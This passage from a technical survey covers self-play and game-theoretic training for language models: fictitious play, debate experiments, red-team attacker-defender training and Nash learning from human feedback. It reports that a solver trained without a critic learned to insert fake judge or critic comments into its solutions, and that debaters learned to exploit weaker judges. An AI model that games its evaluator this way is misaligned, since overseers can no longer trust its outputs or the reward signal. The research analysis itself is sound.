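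Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have to prove honesty separately, as a property of their protocol. They prove completeness, meaning that an honest prover with a suitable argument wins, and soundness, meaning that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover. A suitable argument must be stable, so that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly affect the conclusion. (A later revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability.) If the prover can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, so even debaters at an exact equilibrium may fail to establish a correct answer.

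## What language-model self-play has used instead

In the main debate training runs published so far, a language model argues against its current self, a small change to its weights makes the winning arguments more likely, and it argues again. These runs have not used best-response averaging, which would take hundreds of training runs by the estimate above. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method much closer to fictitious play, but the model writes its strategies in words and its weights never change.

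### Small steps against past opponents

Fictitious play jumps to a best response in every round. A training run takes gradient steps, each of which improves the current strategy slightly. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) gives a formula for combining such steps with past opponents. If $x(t)$ is the agent at time $t$, it changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} \propto \int_0^t \kappa(t,s)\, v\big(x(t), x(s)\big)\, ds,$$

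where $v(x(t),x(s))$ is the change that would most improve the agent's results against its earlier self $x(s)$, and $\kappa$ sets how much each earlier self counts. With $\kappa = 1/t$, all of them count equally. If all the weight is on the present, the formula describes ordinary self-play.

Even with equal weights, this isn't fictitious play, so Robinson's theorem doesn't apply. The agent moves gradually instead of jumping to a best response, and training produces the latest version of the agent, not the average of all versions.

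AlphaStar (2019), DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, is the large-scale precedent for training against past opponents, and *SPADE* (2026) lists it among the forerunners of self-play with language models. AlphaStar kept a league of separately trained agents and chose opponents by prioritised fictitious self-play. *FootsiesGym* applies the same rule to saved versions of a single agent. The agent plays its current self in 80% of games. In the rest, it plays saved version $i$ with probability proportional to $\sqrt{1-\hat p_i}$, where $\hat p_i$ is its estimated win rate against that version. If the agent beats three saved versions 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, they get 16%, 37% and 47% of the games against saved versions, whereas fictitious play would give each a third.

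A version that the agent always beats gets no games. This saves computation but can remove opponents the agent still needs. In the previous section's lying game, A's early lies stayed in its average and kept B ready to refute them. Under the prioritised rule, B would stop meeting the lying version of A once B always beat it, and might then forget how to refute lies. The lying version would return to training only after B lost to it again in new test games.

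### Debate training

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on transcripts of debates between humans and between copies of GPT-4, then had it debate itself. Given two speeches for the same side, training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side, with a penalty for moving far from a fixed reference policy. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. After training, the judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often when the model debated itself.

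They found no such trend for a "consultant" that argues for one answer without an opponent. But most of the difference from debate disappeared when the judge saw two consultants' speeches for opposite answers side by side. Much of the benefit may therefore come from hearing both sides rather than from the debaters' replies to each other.

Arnesen and colleagues didn't measure exploitability, but their win rates give some lower bounds. They tried several ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward. A debater trained on the logarithm of the confidence won 79% of debates against the model it started from. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the starting model could therefore gain at least 0.58 in each role by switching to the trained debater's strategy, for a duality gap of at least 1.16 out of a possible 2. The same debater won 41% of debates against one trained on the confidence itself,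 so its gap is at least 0.36. These figures don't show how large the best debater's gap is, because nobody trained an opponent to beat it. In general, a win over an earlier version shows that the earlier version was exploitable, but the new version may be just as exploitable in some other way.

Kenton and colleagues used much stronger models for their game between a solver and a critic. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both roles, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. They trained both roles at once on each batch of debates, so each role always faced the current version of the other. For comparison, they also trained a solver without a critic and one rewarded using an answer key.

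| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge only, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The 2.1-point gain closes 45% of the gap to training with the answer key. It comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

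The difference was larger later in training. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The judge's verdicts became less reliable and the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because someone training on questions without known answers can't tell when to stop.

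Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling when they matched solvers with critics from at most 5% of the training run earlier or later. Solvers improved against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and critics improved for about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently. The players may have been near an equilibrium, or they may have stopped finding better arguments. Comparing only nearby versions could also miss a slow cycle. If a player moved gradually from rock to paper to scissors, each version would beat the one just before it, so every comparison between neighbouring versions would look like progress.

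Other debate experiments have had more trouble with the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a weaker judge has also raised accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters learned to exploit the judge and that preventing this remains an open problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the prover-estimator game and report misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

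### Is a changing opponent necessary?

Kenton and colleagues also tried critics with fixed weights. In preliminary experiments, using them worked no better than using no critic, and the team concluded that solver and critic have to learn together. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment found nearly the opposite, using a substitute for training that does not change the weights.

For each question, Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. This took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost about $500 per question. A weaker model then scored the resulting debates. To imitate a trained player, the researchers calculated how often each option would be the best of $n$ random draws. If an option has rank $r$ among $N$, with $N$ the best, this probability is

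$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n .$$

With $N = 50$ and $n = 10$, the best solution's probability rises from 2% to 18%. The same method optimises the critic towards the critiques that most reduce the solver's performance.

Adding a critic usually made the selected solutions more accurate, but optimising the critic as well had no statistically significant effect on accuracy across 28 questions in programming, formal mathematics and visual puzzles. Arcadia Alignment notes that the questions may have been too easy, or the pressure on the solver too weak, for a better critic to matter.

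The two results may be compatible. In Arcadia Alignment's method the solver starts afresh on every question, so it can't carry a trick from one question to the next. During a training run the solver can reuse a trick across questions, and a fixed critic can't learn to expose it. Neither group tried a mixture of past critics, which would keep changing without depending entirely on the latest one.

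### Attackers, defenders and games of hiding

Safety training has a similar structure, in which an attacker writes prompts meant to elicit harmful output and a defender learns to resist them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both roles. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses two separate models, and the game between them needn't be zero-sum. If it isn't, even exact fictitious play might not converge.

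*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that trains against multiple different defenders at once. Early experiments used a single defender, and adding more made the attacks more varied. The attacker trains against a population of current defenders, not a record of past opponents.

*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) comes closer to using a record. It trains a model on a repeated hider-seeker game against a frozen copy of its previous version. After 75 updates, the newly trained version becomes the next frozen opponent, and the process runs three times. Each time, the program collects four 50-round matches for each role.

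| Work | Opponent during training | What ties the model to its past |
|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | current model | penalty for leaving a reference policy |
| Kenton and colleagues | current model in the other role | only the small size of each step |
| Self-RedTeam | current model in the other role | reference policy |
| *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* | separate model that also learns | penalty for leaving a reference policy |
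| *GPT-Red* | several defenders that also learn | only the small size of each step |
| *Beyond Successful Play* | previous version, frozen | only the previous version |

None of these opponents is the average of all past strategies. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), in which one model invents tasks and solves them, also uses the current model on both sides. Rudolph and colleagues point out that policy-gradient methods without regularisation generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in games with hidden information, so the ties in the last column may matter a lot.

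The best evidence against cycling comes from *GPT-Red*. On one type of task, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, a later attacker would have done worse than earlier ones against some of the older defenders. But the comparison tests only whether attackers improved, not defenders, and it doesn't measure how well a new attacker could do against the final defender.

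The results in *Beyond Successful Play* give a rough lower bound on the duality gap. One version of its model trained for 300 updates against a frozen copy of its starting point. In 50-round matches, it won about 27 points in either role against a simple program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. Those wins did not reveal how much it could lose to another opponent. Against GPT-5.4, it lost 11.9 points as the seeker and 10.4 as the hider. GPT-5.4 is one possible response in each role, so the model's duality gap is at least 11.9 + 10.4 = 22.3 points per match, apart from sampling error over 20 matches per role.

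When the version trained in three rounds played both roles, the seeker's lead grew from 6.8 points at the start to 17 at the end. The game has a single value, and these two results differ by 10.2 points, so at least one of them is 5.1 points or more from that value. The gap of the pair of players that produced it must be at least as large.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Researchers have used game theory most directly in preference training, which adjusts a model to produce the answers that people prefer. The usual method gives each answer a score. But if raters prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no scores can represent their preferences.

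Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2023 to deal with such cases. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its answer. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the regularised version, which subtracts $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu)$ from the payoff of a policy $\pi$ to penalise it for differing from a reference policy $\mu$, usually the model before this stage of training. The goal is an equilibrium of this regularised game.

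In its simplest form, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-c}\, \mu(y)^{c}\, e^{(c/\tau)\,P(y \succ \pi_t)},$$

where $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to one from the current policy, and $c$ is a step size between 0 and 1. This is the same update as magnetic mirror descent, in different notation. Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, makes one change: the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. They proved that the latest policy converges to the regularised equilibrium.

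The update uses only the current opponent, yet it has a memory. If training starts at $\mu$, applying the formula again and again gives, after many rounds,

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \mu(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)/\tau},$$

where $\tilde\pi_t$ is a mixture of past policies in which the policy from $k$ rounds before the latest opponent has weight $c(1-c)^k$. The new policy is thus a softened best response to an average of past opponents, as in fictitious play, but with older opponents gradually forgotten. With $c = 0.01$, an opponent's weight halves about every 69 rounds. A program that stores every probability follows this formula exactly, and a neural network trained by gradient steps follows it only approximately.

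A memory that is too short makes play unstable. Take three answers that beat one another in a circle with certainty, and let $\mu$ choose each equally often. Near the equilibrium, each update turns the policy's deviation and multiplies its size by

$$\sqrt{(1-c)^2 + \frac{c^2}{12\tau^2}} .$$

The deviation shrinks only if $c$ is less than about $24\tau^2$. With $\tau = 0.1$ the exact limit is 0.21, but with $\tau = 0.01$ it is 0.0024, so the memory must cover more than 400 rounds. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves a similar stability condition for more general policies. It then removes the condition by adding a second anchor, the policy from the previous outer round, which changes only occasionally.

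*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proves faster convergence. Each update shrinks the distance to the regularised equilibrium by a constant factor, so the number of updates needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. The proof assumes that the policy can set the probability of each answer separately, which a neural network can't do. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that most analyses assume the preference game is known, although in practice a program has to explore to learn it from comparisons.

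These rates look far better than those for fictitious play, but they lead to a different destination. At the regularised equilibrium $\pi^*$, no change of strategy can raise a player's payoff by more than the extra penalty it costs. For any set of answers to which the reference policy gives a total probability of $m$, the gain from always choosing an answer in that set (with the relative frequencies that $\mu$ gives them) is therefore at most

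$$\tau \ln \frac{1}{m} .$$

With $\tau = 0.01$ and $m = 1/1000$, an opponent could win at most 57% of comparisons this way. The bound weakens as $m$ shrinks, and below about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ it no longer rules out the opponent winning every time. In debate, the equilibrium therefore offers good protection against arguments that the reference model might well have made, in any wording, but it may offer none against a new way of misleading the judge that the reference model would almost never have produced.

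A related method, SPIN, trains a model to distinguish human answers from those of its own previous version. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) adds answers from the initial model as a fixed reference. Training then uses answers from the latest and first versions of the model, but none from the versions in between.

### Why averaging weights is not averaging strategies

Munos and colleagues proposed a version of their method in which the opponent is a single network whose weights are a moving average of past weights. This avoids the inconvenience of storing many past models, but the opponent can differ a great deal from the average strategy.

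A rock-paper-scissors player might have just three weights, one score per action, which it converts into probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. In each round, it gives a score of 10 to the action it favors and 0 to the others. If it favors rock in nine rounds and paper in one, its average strategy plays paper 10% of the time. Its average weights are (9, 1, 0), however, and a player with those weights plays paper only 0.03% of the time. An opponent preparing for that player could ignore paper almost entirely.

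Averaging weights has a further problem in networks with several layers. Different weights can produce the same strategy, and averaging them can produce a different one. For example, if a network multiplies two weights to get a score, the pairs (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give 4, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. If the versions differ only slightly, averaging their weights gives nearly the same result as averaging their strategies, but then the past versions also add little variety.

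Averaging the models' probabilities for each next word doesn't work either, unless the program applies the same reach weights as in a game tree. These weights can become very unequal within a single speech. If one past debater gives each word a probability of 0.5 and another gives each word 0.4, the first should count 87 times as much after 20 words. Picking one past debater at random for each whole debate avoids having to calculate the weights.

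### Latest opponent or past mixture?

Of these language-model experiments, only the one by Shen and colleagues compares the two directly. For each player, a fixed Qwen3.5-35B model writes a strategy in plain language. In every round, the model summarises all the opponent's past strategies and writes a new strategy to beat the summary. At the end, it summarises each player's own strategies into one, and another copy of the model plays the game by following it. The alternative version has no summaries, and each new strategy responds only to the opponent's latest one.

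The summary is a way to avoid two obstacles that *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes in its own adaptation of fictitious play to negotiation. A program can't count how often an opponent makes each statement, because exact statements rarely recur, and it can't search all possible replies for the best one. But a summary is less exact than a true average. If an opponent's strategies were "always bluff" once and "never bluff" three times, the average strategy bluffs in a quarter of games, while a summary might read "rarely bluffs" or omit the bluff.

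Shen and colleagues ran both versions for four rounds on 13 games and negotiations, with eight random seeds. They measured strength as the average result against the other methods in the study. To measure robustness, they had a model rewrite an opposing strategy ten times to exploit the finished strategy, and recorded the finished strategy's worst result. The averages over the other twelve games are calculated from their published means.

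| Games | Strength: latest | Strength: summary | Robustness: latest | Robustness: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.491 | 0.533 | 0.374 | 0.421 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 0.899 | 0.500 | 0.469 | 0.125 |
| The other 12 | 0.457 | 0.535 | 0.366 | 0.446 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.505 | 0.583 | 0.305 | 0.324 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.373 | 0.551 | 0.477 | 0.578 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, which isn't zero-sum, a player does best by always defecting, so remembering earlier strategies only hurts. The summary of those strategies helps in most of the other games, especially where players have to be unpredictable. It helps less in games such as tic-tac-toe and Nim, where nothing is hidden and a player can work out a good move from the current position. Debates with alternating turns and a shared transcript are also games of this kind.

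*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its card-playing agents did slightly better when they trained against their current selves than against saved earlier versions. The paper's explanation is that old versions make mistakes the agent has already learned to exploit, so the agent learns little from playing them.

In Shen and colleagues' comparison, removing the summaries changes both the opponent each new strategy faces and the strategy the method finally returns, so the improvement could come from either change. The robustness figures also depend on the attacker, which for most methods did best within the first four rewrites and often did worse after that.

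Four rounds are also too few to judge convergence. Exact fictitious play on rock-paper-scissors still has a gap of 1 after four rounds, half the largest possible value. Shen and colleagues leave the convergence rate of their method as an open problem.
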